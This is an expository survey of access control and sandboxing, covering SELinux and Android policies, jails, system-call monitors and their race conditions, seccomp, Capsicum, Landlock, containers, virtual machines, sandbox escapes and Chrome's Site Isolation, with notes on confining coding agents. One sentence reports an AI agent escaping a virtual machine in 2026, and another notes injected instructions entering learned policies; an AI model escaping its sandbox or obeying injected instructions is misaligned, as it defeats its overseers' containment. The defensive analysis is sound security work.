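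Apple's sandbox comes from a parallel effort, the TrustedBSD project, which built a framework of kernel hooks for FreeBSD, a free Unix system. FreeBSD first included the framework in 2003. Several policy modules can be active at once, and any one of them can deny access. Apple adopted the framework in Mac OS X 10.5 in 2007 and wrote a module for it, known as Seatbelt.

Seatbelt profiles resemble AppArmor's more than SELinux's because they can name files by path. A program can apply a profile to itself as it starts but cannot remove it afterwards, and any program it launches inherits the restrictions. Developers can therefore confine their own applications without asking an administrator to change the whole machine's policy, which is convenient for makers of coding agents.

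### How large real policies become

SELinux is useful because it controls access in fine detail, but that detail also makes its policies long. Flask's file server already had 24 permissions for directory operations alone. The example policy for early versions of SELinux needed six allow rules just to let administrators run one program that loads kernel modules.

In *Characterizing SEAndroid Policies in the Wild* (2015), Reshetova, Bonazzi and colleagues counted 102,645 allow rules in a minimal desktop policy for Fedora 22. Android's developers had written their policy from scratch, partly to keep it small, and the reference version for Android 5.0 had 4,096 allow rules. But phone manufacturers must add rules for their own drivers and services, and the total on eight commercial devices ranged from 4,748 to 15,921.

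Some of the added rules were broader than necessary. On the LG G3, Reshetova and colleagues found more than 900 rules for the domain for system applications, compared with 46 in the reference policy. An anti-virus program shared that domain with many other pre-installed applications, so a permission added for one was available to all. Manufacturers also left many objects with default types. Unrelated files or devices then had the same label, and a service that needed one gained access to the others.

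Some rules were also useless. One device's policy let untrusted apps execute a program file belonging to the phone's protected environment for sensitive operations, but the rule had no effect, only because another necessary permission was missing. Apart from some access to unlabelled files, Reshetova and colleagues did not find that untrusted apps could use default labels to reach sensitive objects. They found unnecessary risk more than working attacks.

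*An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (2018) reports an automated study of 16,100 changes to Android's policy between 2012 and August 2018. One line of a policy can stand for many permissions because it may refer to whole groups of domains or types, so the study expanded the rules before measuring them. By this measure, complexity grew roughly exponentially.

A larger policy can be stricter than a smaller one. After researchers disclosed the Stagefright flaws in Android's media software in 2015, Google split the media service into several processes with fewer permissions each. This required more domains and rules, but a flaw in one process then gave an attacker less access. But people have to understand the whole policy to know whether a change has made it stricter. They also have to consider the ordinary Unix permissions. *Analysis of SEAndroid Policies* (2017), which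 describes Android's protection as "only as good as the policy", examines these permissions together with the SELinux rules.

### Confining less, and learning rules from logs

Fedora first shipped SELinux in 2004 with a strict policy that covered the whole system, including the programs people ran themselves. The policy interfered with so much ordinary use that the next release, later that year, switched to a "targeted" policy, which confined selected network services and left most other processes in an unconfined domain, where SELinux permits almost everything. Red Hat Enterprise Linux also used a targeted policy in 2005.

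The compromise made sense for servers, because strangers on the internet could reach network services directly. But it leaves programs that people start themselves largely unprotected. A coding agent that a developer starts from a shell on such a machine also runs unconfined, even with SELinux on, unless someone sets up a special domain for it.

Administrators can also put SELinux in permissive mode, in which it logs violations but does not block them. This is useful for testing a policy, but a single command turns off enforcement for the whole machine, and a frustrated administrator may never turn it back on. Android 4.3 also used permissive mode, and version 4.4 enforced the rules for only a few core services. One change in the history of Android's policy is titled "Make all domains unconfined". Google did not require an enforced domain for every process until version 5.0, in 2014.

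Another shortcut is to generate rules from logged denials. An administrator runs a program in permissive mode and passes the denials to a tool called `audit2allow`, which writes rules to permit everything in them. This saves a great deal of work, but if the program did something it shouldn't have during the test, the new rules permit that too. Reshetova and colleagues suspected that such tools had produced many of the excessive rules on phones, and the history of Android's own policy also contains rules made from logged denials.

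### A test with 39 people

*Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications* (Schreuders, McGill and Payne, 2011) tested how well people could write policies themselves. The 39 participants who finished were mainly information technology students and members of a Linux user group and a security association. Each used SELinux, AppArmor and a new system, FBAC-LSM, in random order, after watching videos on how the systems worked. In FBAC-LSM, the user chooses a program's purpose, such as "Web Browser" or "Game", and fills in details like where it may save files.

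Participants had to use each system to confine two programs, the Opera web browser and a Tetris game that the researchers had altered to act as a Trojan horse. The game tried to read passwords, change system files and contact other computers.

| | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced policy for Opera | 7 of 31 (23%) | 25 of 38 (66%) | 35 of 39 (90%) |
| Enforced policy, and Opera still ran | 3 of 31 (10%) | 14 of 38 (37%) | 34 of 39 (87%) |
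| Enforced policy for the game | 2 of 9 (22%) | 27 of 38 (71%) | 32 of 39 (82%) |
| Mean usability score, out of 100 | 35 | 55 | 70 |

The totals differ because Schreuders and colleagues excluded some results. Seven SELinux machines would no longer start, apparently because of rules the participants had written, so the figures for SELinux may be too favourable. A conflict with an existing SELinux rule prevented 22 people from creating a policy for the game, which leaves too few results to say much about SELinux in that test.

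Some participants thought they had finished when they had not. Ten AppArmor policies and three SELinux policies for Opera were created but not enforced. The SELinux tools left a new policy in permissive mode until the user edited a file by hand, and some people forgot. FBAC-LSM enforced new policies by default, and none of its policies had this problem.

The game revealed a more serious weakness in learning policies from behaviour. AppArmor recorded what the program did and then asked the user to approve each action. Many people clicked "Allow" for almost everything. Doctoral students, security professionals and system administrators were among those who noticed nothing suspicious. On 28 of the 38 AppArmor machines, the game could afterwards read the system's hashed passwords. Eleven of the 38 had no enforced policy for the game, so at least 17 of the 27 enforced policies allowed it. With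 FBAC-LSM, about 2 of 32 did.

Policy learning worked better when the program was not malicious. Among people who had enforced Opera policies in both AppArmor and FBAC-LSM, the AppArmor policies let the browser use an average of 4.7 of 23 sensitive resources, compared with 7.8 for FBAC-LSM. But only 57% of those AppArmor policies let Opera run at all.

One of the researchers had created FBAC-LSM, but the participants were not told. The tools date from around 2009, and a browser and a game are a small sample, so the scores may be a poor guide to today's software. The failure with the Trojan horse is harder to attribute to old tools, because a person who approves rules from a log has to recognise which of the program's actions are wrong. Users of Claude Code face a similar task when they review its permission requests. For agents, learning has the further drawback that a log of one task may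 not cover the next. If an agent followed an injected instruction during the recorded run, the log will also contain the attacker's actions.

### Where mandatory policies have worked

Android avoids most of these problems because phone users never write policy. Google maintains the reference rules, manufacturers extend them, and the system assigns each app to a domain based on its signing key. *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* credits this arrangement with bringing mandatory access control to billions of devices.

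Google also limits what manufacturers can add. Its policy contains `neverallow` rules, which forbid any allow rule from granting a certain access. One of them prevents every process except `init`, which starts the others, from changing certain security-sensitive kernel settings. If a manufacturer adds a conflicting rule, the policy does not compile. Since Android 5.1, manufacturers have not been allowed to change Google's `neverallow` rules. Google has used these rules to rule out some of the mistakes that Reshetova and colleagues found, such as letting manufacturers' services set system properties that have the default type. The rules apply to every manufacturer's phones, but they prevent only errors that Google has anticipated.

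The policy was meant to stop attacks like GingerBreak and Exploid on early Android phones. Both exploited flaws in system services that ran with almost unlimited privileges, and gave the attacker control of the whole phone. Stephen Smalley and Robert Craig, who brought SELinux to Android, reported in 2013 that their policy blocked both, even on versions that still had the flaws. Both attacks were already public, so this didn't test the policy against unknown attacks. SELinux is also part of the kernel, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can turn it off.

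A flaw in runc, disclosed in February 2019, gave SELinux a less artificial test. Runc is a program that starts containers, which are isolated groups of processes that share the machine's kernel. Code inside a container could overwrite the host's copy of runc and so gain full control of the host. The fix made runc work from a protected copy of itself. On Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7, the default SELinux policy already blocked the attack, because container processes ran in a domain that could not write to the host's program files. One Fedora package ran container processes in the more privileged domain meant for the container software itself, so SELinux did not block the attack there.

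## Confining single programs, and how they got out, 1979 to 2026

Fedora's targeted policy confined network services but not most of the programs that people start themselves. Other developers worked on confining one program at a time, sometimes without an administrator's help.

### From chroot to jails

The oldest tool is the Unix system call `chroot`, which Klara Systems, a company that works on FreeBSD, dates to the Seventh Edition of Unix in 1979. It changes the directory that a process treats as the top of the file system, so the process can no longer name files outside that directory. The FreeBSD developer Poul-Henning Kamp has called it a "name-space based hack" that nobody intended as a security mechanism, but servers that let strangers download files came to rely on it.

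A process confined by `chroot` could still observe and interfere with other processes, use the network without restriction, and escape its directory. *Jails* (Kamp and Watson, 2000) sorts the known escapes into three classes, all of which worked because the kernel did not enforce the new root directory strictly enough. In the repaired version, the kernel records that directory and stops the process from going above it. It also blocks `chroot` calls from a process that still has a directory open.

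Web-hosting companies needed more than this, because they wanted to give each customer root, the all-powerful Unix administrator account, on a machine that many customers shared. Kamp and Watson built the jail for them, and it first appeared in FreeBSD 4.0. Each jail has its own directory tree and one network address. Its processes cannot leave it, and they cannot see or signal any process outside. Root inside a jail can install software and change file ownership, but cannot load code into the kernel or reconfigure the network.

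The FreeBSD kernel checked for root's special powers in about 260 places. Kamp and Watson reviewed all of these checks and let a jailed root pass only about 35. New kernel code denies these powers to a jailed root unless the programmer decides otherwise. But all jails run on the same kernel, and they are not designed to block covert channels.

### Monitors that filter system calls

By 1996 web browsers were passing downloaded documents to helper programs that were not designed for hostile input. One was Ghostscript, a viewer with more than 60,000 lines of code. The PostScript documents it displays are programs, and older versions of Ghostscript let them read and write the user's files.

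*A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) presented Janus, a monitor for such helpers. Janus ran as an ordinary process and used a debugging feature of the Solaris operating system to stop the helper at each sensitive system call. It compared the call and its arguments with a policy and denied anything the policy did not explicitly allow. Under the sample policy, a helper could use one directory freely, read certain shared files, and connect to the network only to draw in its own window.

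Goldberg and colleagues kept these checks out of the kernel because users would have needed an administrator to install them there, and a bug in new kernel code could have exposed the whole machine. A bug in Janus would leave users no worse off than before, since the system's ordinary permissions still applied.

*Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* (Provos, 2003) describes a hybrid called Systrace. Its kernel component immediately allows or denies simple system calls and refers the rest to a separate policy process. If the policy process crashes, the kernel kills every program that process was monitoring. Systrace can also generate a policy by recording a training run, which carries the same risk as `audit2allow`.

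### The check-then-use race

Both monitors inspected a call before the kernel carried it out, and the delay between inspection and execution was a serious weakness. When a program opens a file, it gives the kernel the memory address of the file's name. The monitor reads the name and approves it, and then the kernel reads it again. If another thread (a part of the same program that runs at the same time) changes the name in between, the kernel opens a file that the monitor never approved.

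Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) described several forms of this race from work on later versions of Janus. For example, a name can refer to a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, and somebody can redirect the link after the check so that the same name leads to a different file. Garfinkel went through three attempts to prevent this by restricting what a confined program could do with links. Each missed a case: links that already existed, links inside a directory that the program could rename, and links in the middle of a path.

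Changes to the arguments in memory were easier to prevent. Janus's kernel module copied the arguments into kernel memory before the check, so the monitor and the kernel used the same copy. This took about a quarter of the module's code, which was under 2,000 lines. Janus still did not support multithreaded programs, because threads share other state that can change after the check.

Provos knew about the race and wrote that Systrace prevented it by replacing the program's arguments with the copies it had checked. Watson got past this protection in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007), because Systrace put the copies in a reserved part of the program's own memory, which the program's threads shared. In one jail built on Systrace, a confined program could use a network address that its policy prohibited. In another test, Watson falsified the log of commands,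 which hid everything the attacker did afterwards.

Watson attacked three such systems and reported a 100% success rate. In one, the Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit, the gap between check and use often lasted less than five millionths of a second. Watson found such flaws in 16 of the toolkit's 23 sets of rules for Unix by testing some sets and inspecting the others.

Watson argued that a system-call filter falls short of the 1972 reference monitor because it cannot stop an object from changing while the kernel uses it, even though the filter is small, sits in protected memory and intercepts every call. The lasting fix is to check inside the kernel at the point of use, as SELinux and the TrustedBSD framework do, ideally while the kernel holds a lock on the object. Watson had co-designed the TrustedBSD framework and so was not neutral, but the successful attacks are strong evidence for the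 argument. The objection to kernel changes had also weakened since 1996 because operating-system developers now maintained such frameworks themselves.

### Programs that restrict themselves

Linux's seccomp avoids the race by examining less of each system call. The original version, from 2005, let a process give up all but a few calls, such as those for reading, writing and exiting. Since 2012 a process has also been able to install a filter, a short program that the kernel runs on each later call. The filter can read the call's number and the values passed directly with it, which cannot change before the kernel uses them. If a value is an address, the filter cannot read the memory there, so it cannot tell one file name from another.

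The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* says that system-call filtering "isn't a sandbox" but a tool for people who build sandboxes. Most programs never use many of Linux's system calls, and a filter that blocks the unused ones can keep an attacker from reaching any bugs in them.

A filter can also refer a call to a supervising process, which may bring the race back. The supervisor can copy the arguments and check its copy, but if it then lets the original call continue, the kernel reads the program's memory again. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for commands run by AI agents that handles this more safely. When a network connection needs a check, the supervisor makes the connection itself, using the address it has checked, and never releases the original call.

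Capsicum is closer to Hardy's capabilities. Watson, Anderson and colleagues designed it for FreeBSD and described it in *Capsicum* (2010). A process that enters capability mode permanently loses access to system-wide names, including file paths, process numbers and network addresses. It keeps the files and connections it already has open, and other processes can pass it more. Each file or connection can have its own list of permitted operations, chosen from about 60.

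Capsicum lets a confined process that holds a directory open files below it, but rejects any path containing `..` ("the directory above"). This is because two cooperating sandboxes could otherwise rearrange the directories during a lookup and escape the one they were confined to. Watson and colleagues considered more flexible ways to prevent this race but thought them riskier.

Landlock, which Linux has included since 2021, lets any process restrict itself without an administrator. The process lists directories and what it may do in each, and the kernel enforces the list on it and on everything it starts. A process can add restrictions later but can never remove them. According to *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the mechanism can also limit network ports, the use of root's individual powers and the creation of namespaces, which are private views of system resources.

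Landlock's network rules specify port numbers rather than particular computers. A rule could let the pump buyer's agent use port 443, the usual port for secure websites, but the agent could then contact any site that uses that port.

### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

Linux containers are similar to jails. Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the file system, the process list and the network, while control groups limit how much memory and processor time the group can use. Docker, released in 2013, made containers popular by packaging a program with all the files it needs. Krzyzanowski (2020), in *Application Sandboxing*, notes that namespaces cannot express finer rules, for example that a program may only read text files in the user's home directory.

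All containers on a machine normally share the host's kernel. Google's gVisor, released in 2018, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that handles the container's system calls itself and makes a smaller set of calls to the host, so an attacker in the container may never reach a bug in the host's version of a call. But system calls become slower, and some software does not work properly. Wang and Zheng consider this a particular problem for tools that build programs.

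Firecracker, which Amazon also released in 2018, starts a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel and only a few simulated devices. It uses the processor's support for virtual machines through KVM, a component of the host's kernel. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside the virtual machine must still get past Firecracker, KVM or the hardware to reach the host.

The table compares these mechanisms. The hardware belongs to the trusted computing base in every case.

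| Mechanism | Shared with the host | Start-up cost | Trusted software |
|---|---|---|---|
| chroot | Kernel, process list, network | About 1 microsecond | Host kernel |
| Jail | Kernel | One system call, plus starting the programs inside | Host kernel |
| Janus, Systrace | Kernel, and whatever the policy allows | Starting a monitor | Host kernel and monitor |
| Capsicum | Kernel, and any files or connections passed in | About 1 microsecond, or 1.5 milliseconds with a new process | Host kernel and the code that sets up the sandbox |
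| Landlock with seccomp (Sandlock) | Kernel, and whatever the policy allows | About 6 milliseconds | Host kernel and supervisor |
| Docker container | Kernel | About 300 milliseconds | Host kernel and container software |
| gVisor | Part of the kernel's interface | About 200 milliseconds | gVisor and host kernel |
| Firecracker | Hardware and KVM | About 100 milliseconds | Firecracker and host kernel, including KVM |

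Watson and colleagues measured the times for `chroot` and Capsicum on a machine of that period. The millisecond figures in the last four rows are approximations from Wang and Zheng, who were comparing their own product with its rivals. Docker's time includes preparing a container's files and network, so it does not mean that containers are inherently slower to start than virtual machines. A delay of 300 milliseconds per command would noticeably slow an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute, but a developer could avoid most of the delay by keeping one container open.

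### Flaws in the shared kernel

As with SELinux, an attacker who takes over the kernel can usually escape a sandbox that depends on it. *The Sandbox Roulette* (Wojtczuk and Kashyap, 2013) demonstrated this against two commercial sandboxes, Sandboxie and BufferZone Pro, using a flaw in how Windows schedules threads that let a program run its own code with the kernel's privileges. Sandboxie enforced its rules through a driver in the same kernel, so an attacker could disable the driver or move to a process outside the sandbox.

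Microsoft had patched the flaw in 2012, but Wojtczuk and Kashyap counted 30 vulnerability entries in February 2013 alone for one Windows component that handles graphics. The sandbox in Google's Chrome browser blocked some kernel attacks because they required the attacker to start a process or change certain settings, but it had to let web pages use fonts, which Windows processed in the kernel. On an unpatched machine, opening a page with a malformed font could crash Windows.

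Wojtczuk and Kashyap recommended putting the whole operating system inside a virtual machine, an approach used in the security software sold by their employer, Bromium. They argued that a carefully restricted virtual machine exposes far less functionality to an attacker than an operating system does. Escape is still possible, and an AI agent got out of a virtual machine in 2026.

### Helpers outside the sandbox

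A confined program often needs a more privileged program to act for it. Garfinkel's example is a Unix service that looks up user accounts. A user may let a confined program contact the service without realising that this exposes information the policy was meant to protect. Adobe Reader used a privileged process to handle requests from a confined one, and a bug in the privileged process allowed the first known real-world escape from Reader's sandbox, in February 2013.

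Runc, the program that starts containers, has had several faults of this kind, including one in 2019 that let code in a container overwrite runc itself. Runc has root privileges on the host while it sets up a container, but it handles files that an attacker may control.

In January 2024 runc's maintainers disclosed that runc could leave a host directory open when it started a process in a container. A malicious container could use this to reach the host's files. The repaired version closes such directories and checks that the new process's working directory is inside the container.

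Three more flaws in runc were disclosed in November 2025. As runc starts a container, it attaches certain files and writes certain settings, and it did not check carefully enough that each file was the one it expected. An attacker who substituted another file at the right moment could redirect these operations and gain control of the host. The fix makes runc verify the object it has actually opened. In each of these cases runc was a confused deputy, but the three 2025 flaws also involved a check-then-use race, so the categories overlap.

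### Permissions the program did not need

A sandbox can also enforce a bad policy correctly. Watson and colleagues found an example in Fedora's SELinux policy for Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is based on. Chromium divides its work among several confined processes, but the policy put them all in one domain, so they could interfere with one another. The policy also let them use the terminal and read every file in `/etc`, the directory for system settings.

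Watson and colleagues identified this as a weakness but did not report an attack. They thought the policy was so broad because narrow policies are hard to write and maintain. SELinux policies for containers now avoid the shared domain's main problem by giving each container's label a different pair of categories. The file permissions have to be fixed separately, by listing only the settings that the browser uses.

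The FreeBSD program that obtains a computer's network address had a similar problem. Its developers had already moved the risky code into a process without root's powers, but that process could still write arbitrary messages to the system log, change the record of assigned addresses and perform many operations on a network connection. Capsicum could remove some of these permissions with a two-line change, but restricting the rest would have taken more work.

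### Shared hardware

Two programs with separate kernels and no shared files may still share a processor. L1 Terminal Fault, an Intel processor flaw disclosed in August 2018, let code in one virtual machine read data that another virtual machine or the host had left in the processor's fastest cache, a small store for recently used data. The flaw was related to the Spectre attacks of the same year.

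The repaired host software clears this cache before it runs a virtual machine. That is not enough on processors that run two threads on a core at once, because both threads share the core's cache. Operators of those machines had to turn off thread sharing or use separate cores for virtual machines that should not be trusted with each other's data. Both measures can reduce performance, much as Lampson had expected masking covert channels to do.

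### Why sandboxes are hard to use well

The amount of code needed to confine the same browser can vary widely between systems. Watson and colleagues compared six ways of confining Chromium's processes, including their own system, Capsicum. The Windows version took about 22,000 lines of code, SELinux took 200 and Capsicum took 100. Capsicum needed so little partly because Chromium's developers had already divided the browser into separate processes.

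More code did not guarantee better protection. One Linux version of Chrome's sandbox had more than 11,000 lines of code, yet it let confined processes read any file. The Windows version, as documented in 2010, kept a confined process away from most of the user's files, but the process could contact any internet server and read many USB sticks. Wojtczuk and Kashyap found that Chrome had blocked access to those sticks by 2013.

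Programs also tend to need files and other resources at unexpected times. Watson and colleagues confined tcpdump, a tool that displays network traffic, with only two lines of code. But tcpdump could no longer look up the names of computers, because it did not open the necessary files until after the restrictions began. They also moved the risky parts of gzip, a compression program, into a separate sandbox, which added 409 lines. At first gzip seemed to run faster, but they then discovered that it was not using the compression level the user had chosen, because that setting was not reaching the sandbox.

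Blocking a system call can make a program less safe. Some programs start as root and then give up root privileges before handling outside data. Garfinkel found several FreeBSD services that did not check whether the call to drop those privileges had succeeded. If a sandbox blocked the call, they would keep running as root. Garfinkel advised either allowing such calls or stopping the program.

A sandbox can also be missing without the user noticing. Salaün recommends that programs use whatever Landlock features the running kernel supports, and the sample code continues without protection if Landlock is unavailable. This keeps software working on older systems, but the same program may be much less confined on one machine than on another. Sandlock instead does not run if the kernel lacks the features it requires.

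Experienced programmers can make such mistakes too. An early version of Janus kept its own record of a program's network connections, which could become wrong without Janus detecting it. Experienced Unix programmers had written the code and several other people had looked at it, but nobody found the error until a rewrite several years later. After that, Janus got the information from the kernel instead of keeping a second copy.

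The errors and escapes occur mostly in two places: what a confined program shares with the rest of the machine, and the software that sets up the boundary or carries requests across it. A virtual machine shares less than a container, but some program outside it must still supply the files and network connections that the pump buyer's agent needs.

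## How browsers isolated the web, 2006 to 2026

A web browser runs programs from strangers every time it opens a page. It has to keep those programs away from the user's files and also from one another, because the user may have an unknown blog open in one tab and a bank's site in another.

### The same-origin policy

Browsers separate sites by origin, which is the scheme, host and port of a web address. `https://bank.example` and `https://blog.example` have different hosts, so they are different origins. Under the same-origin policy, a script can read pages and stored data only from its own origin. Similar rules protect cookies, the small records that sites use to remember things such as whether someone has logged in.

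The policy has large exceptions. A page may display images from other sites, run scripts from them, and embed another site's page in a frame, which is a separate window within the page. Sites often embed advertisements and videos this way. The outer page cannot read what is in the frame.

In 2008 most browsers still ran in a single process, so the code that enforced the same-origin policy shared memory with the code that decoded images and ran scripts, and with the data of every open site. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, by Barth, Jackson and Reis, traces this design to NCSA Mosaic, a browser from 1993.

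Those decoders and script engines contained memory errors, such as writing past the end of the space reserved for some data. An attacker who finds such an error can often make the program run code they choose. In a single-process browser, that code could read another site's data from memory without calling the same-origin checks. It also had the user's permissions, so it could usually read files and install software. The same-origin checks failed Anderson's standard for a reference monitor because an attacker could tamper with them and bypass them.

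Internet Explorer 7 ran at a low integrity level on Windows Vista. The effect was like Biba's ban on writing up. An attacker who took over the browser could not change the user's files, but could still read them and send them elsewhere.

Several research groups tried to give each site its own sandbox. Tahoma, from 2006, ran each site in a separate virtual machine. The operator had to publish a list of the site's addresses, and the user had to approve the site. OP, from 2008, isolated every page with SELinux labels and moved the network code, cookies and script interpreter into separate modules. Gazelle, a Microsoft prototype from 2009, gave each origin its own process.

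None of them could handle the whole web. Barth and colleagues noted that OP did not support uploads, downloads or scripts that work across frames, so Gmail would not have run in it. In *Site Isolation*, Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) pointed out that Gazelle could not support pages that change their origin while they are open. Developers of a rival browser wrote both papers, but their claims about missing features are easy to check.

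### Chromium's renderer and broker

Google released Chrome in 2008 with a less ambitious design. Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) explains that perfect code is almost impossible in a project of that size, and that a browser spends most of its time processing input that may be malicious. The developers therefore assumed that attackers would sometimes take over part of the browser, and tried to limit what those attackers could gain.

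Working at Google, Barth and colleagues divided the browser into two kinds of process. The sandboxed renderer parses HTML, decodes images and runs scripts to turn a site's code into a picture of the page. The broker, which they call the browser kernel, has the user's permissions and handles files, the network, cookies, saved passwords and the browser's own windows. Roughly speaking, each tab has its own renderer, and all tabs share one broker.

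On Windows, the sandbox gives the renderer a restricted security token, the credential that Windows checks when a process tries to open a file or another protected object. The restricted token fails almost every such check. The sandbox also limits the renderer's ability to start other processes or use the clipboard. (On Linux, Chrome later used seccomp for part of this job.) To do anything beyond calculating and drawing, the renderer has to send the broker a message, and the broker has a rule for each kind:

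- **Display:** The renderer draws into memory, and the broker copies the picture into the page area of the window. This is meant to stop a captured renderer from painting over the address bar.
- **Keyboard and mouse:** The operating system delivers input to the broker, which forwards it only to the page that the user is working in.
- **Uploads:** The broker shows the window for choosing a file and records the choice. The renderer may then upload that file, but no other, until the renderer closes.
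- **Downloads:** The broker saves files in one folder and refuses certain dangerous file names.
- **Network:** The broker fetches any ordinary web address, but normally refuses addresses that refer to the user's own disk.

As with Hardy's capabilities, the user grants permission to use a file by choosing it, so the browser does not need a separate prompt.

The broker leaves interpreting pages to the renderer, which it treats as a black box that takes in web code and produces pictures. A renderer even decodes the small icon that a site supplies for the browser's own window, because image decoders have a history of flaws. This kept the broker's rules simple, but Barth and colleagues still counted about 700,000 lines of code in it, compared with 1,000,000 in the renderer. Anderson had required that a reference monitor be open to complete analysis, and the broker was too large for that.

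Plug-ins such as Flash Player were another weakness. By default they ran outside the sandbox with all of the user's permissions, because confining them could stop them from working.

### How many flaws the design would have contained

Barth and colleagues assumed an attacker who has a website, can attract visitors and knows of an unpatched flaw in the browser. They estimated that the website would cost about $5, and in an earlier study they had attracted a quarter of a million users for about $50. The design was meant to stop this attacker from installing lasting malware, recording what the user types in other programs, or stealing files.

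To estimate how well it would work, they took the 129 security flaws patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari between July 2007 and July 2008, and worked out where each would have been in Chromium. They placed 87 in the renderer. The table covers the 54 flaws that let attackers run their own code.

| Browser | Renderer | Broker | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer | 9 | 1 | 5 |
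| Firefox | 19 | 5 | 0 |
| Safari | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 38 | 11 | 5 |

The sandbox would therefore have confined the attacker's code in 38 of 54 cases, or about 70%. Extra sandboxing would have done little about the broker's 11 flaws, because in 8 of them the browser passed badly checked input to a system call it had to make anyway.

The 70% figure is an estimate based on other companies' browsers, and it assumes that no attack escapes the sandbox. It also depends on how vendors count bugs, since a single Firefox entry could cover 20 or 30. Barth and colleagues acknowledged that such counts are an imperfect measure of security.

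The developers learned of one flaw only after they had built the sandbox, so it was a small real test of the design. The library that Chromium used to read XML, a format for structured data, could fetch content from other addresses without a same-origin check. The broker blocked requests for files on the user's disk, as intended, but it did fetch pages from other websites.

Barth and colleagues had left that gap deliberately. Chromium isolated the user's computer from the web as a whole, but only the renderer enforced the same-origin policy, and the broker accepted requests on behalf of any site. An attacker who took over a renderer could obtain every site's cookies and all saved passwords, and could read pages from servers behind a company's firewall. Refusing all requests for other sites' content would have broken ordinary pages, which constantly load images from elsewhere.

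### What Spectre changed

That gap became more serious as people moved private data from their own disks to websites. In early 2018, researchers disclosed two processor attacks, Spectre and Meltdown.

Modern processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and executing instructions in advance. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in its cache. A program can time memory accesses to detect those traces and infer data it was not supposed to read, which makes the cache a covert channel in Lampson's terms.

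Researchers showed that a script on a web page could use Spectre to read memory anywhere in its own process, without exploiting a browser bug. If an attacker's page and a bank's page shared a renderer process, even flawless same-origin checks could not protect the bank's data.

Browser makers first made the clocks available to scripts less precise. Most reduced the resolution of a common timer to 20 microseconds or even a millisecond, and they disabled a memory-sharing feature that scripts could use as a clock. This disrupted some web applications, including AutoCAD's. Reis and colleagues did not consider these changes an effective defence, because scripts can build many other clocks and can amplify the differences they measure.

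Some browser makers also changed their JavaScript compilers to block unsafe speculative execution. The changes slowed some workloads by up to 15% and could not stop every variant of the Spectre attack.

A third approach kept other sites' data out of the process. Google had already been working on this for years to protect against renderers that attackers had taken over. It called the result Site Isolation and turned it on for all sites in Chrome 67 for desktop in mid-2018. Chrome could then restore its precise clocks and remove the changes to its compiler.

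### Site Isolation, step by step

In this design, a site is the scheme and registered domain of an address, so `https://bar.foo.example.com:8000` belongs to the site `https://example.com`. Suppose a user opens a recipe blog that carries another company's advertisement, and the blog's owner wants to see the user's bank account.

1. **The broker locks a process to the site.** It works out the blog's site from the address and assigns it a renderer that may handle only that site. If the user goes to another site in the same tab, the broker switches to a different renderer. The tab's history may include half-completed forms from several sites, so the broker keeps it and gives each renderer only its own site's part.
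2. **The advertisement's frame gets a separate process.** The blog's renderer has only a placeholder for the frame, which includes its position and name but not its contents. If a script on the blog sends the frame a message, the broker passes it on. Each renderer draws its own part of the page, and another process combines them, so that neither renderer can copy the other's picture.
3. **The browser filters responses from other sites.** The blog requests the user's bank account page as though it were an image. Previously the bank's response would have entered the renderer's memory, where a Spectre attack could read it even though it could not be displayed as an image. Now the network code, which runs outside the renderer, checks the response first. It tries to block HTML, JSON and most XML from other sites unless they have given permission, because these formats often carry private data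 and a page has no proper use for them as images or scripts.
4. **The broker checks every request for a site's data.** If the owner takes over the renderer and makes it claim to be showing the bank, the broker goes by the lock it recorded earlier. It refuses to hand over the bank's cookies, saved passwords or stored data. An honest renderer would not make such a request, so the broker can treat it as a sign of attack and shut the process down.

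Spectre lets a script read memory but not send false messages. The broker's checks therefore matter mainly when an attacker controls the renderer itself.

The filter had to handle sites that label their files wrongly, for example by marking JavaScript as HTML. Blocking by label alone would have affected 20% of responses. The filter therefore also checks the beginning of a file, and normally blocks it only if the contents match the label. This reduced the share to less than 1%, and most of that blocking had no visible effect. In doubtful cases the filter lets the file through, whereas an allowlist would block it.

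The table compares what an attacker in control of a renderer could reach in each design, without a second flaw.

| Target | Chromium in 2008 | Chrome with Site Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the user's files | Blocked | Blocked |
| Another site's cookies and passwords | Available | Blocked |
| Another site's HTML, JSON or XML | Available | Blocked if the filter recognises it |
| Another site's images and video | Available | Available |
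| Data from another host in the same site | Available | Available |

Images from other sites still enter the renderer, so a malicious image can also attack the page that displays it. Barth and colleagues had criticised OP for the same weakness.

### What it cost

Reis and colleagues measured Site Isolation's overhead by comparing equal-sized groups of Chrome users on Windows, with and without the feature, over two weeks in October 2018.

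| Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Renderer processes, 99th percentile | 35.0 | 52.7 |
| Total memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Total memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |
| Time until a page first shows content, 25th percentile | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same after pressing "back" or "forward", 25th percentile | 177 ms | 227 ms |

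Overall, memory use rose by 9 to 13%, and the time until a page first showed content rose by at most 2.25%. Memory grew much less than the number of processes because each process did less work. Chrome also lets frames from the same site share a renderer across tabs, and keeps a spare renderer ready to hide the start-up time. Going back to an earlier page slowed down more because the page often loads from the computer's own cache, with no network delay to hide the start-up time.

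These figures are good evidence about ordinary use because they come from real browsing with a control group. Memory use can rise much more for individual pages. In a laboratory test that loaded one page at a time, the largest increase was 89%, for a page that needed ten renderers.

The engineering took five years and about 350 contributors, who added or changed some 450,000 lines of code. Most of the difficulty came from frames. Developers had to rewrite features such as searching within a page or printing it, which had relied on the whole page being in one process.

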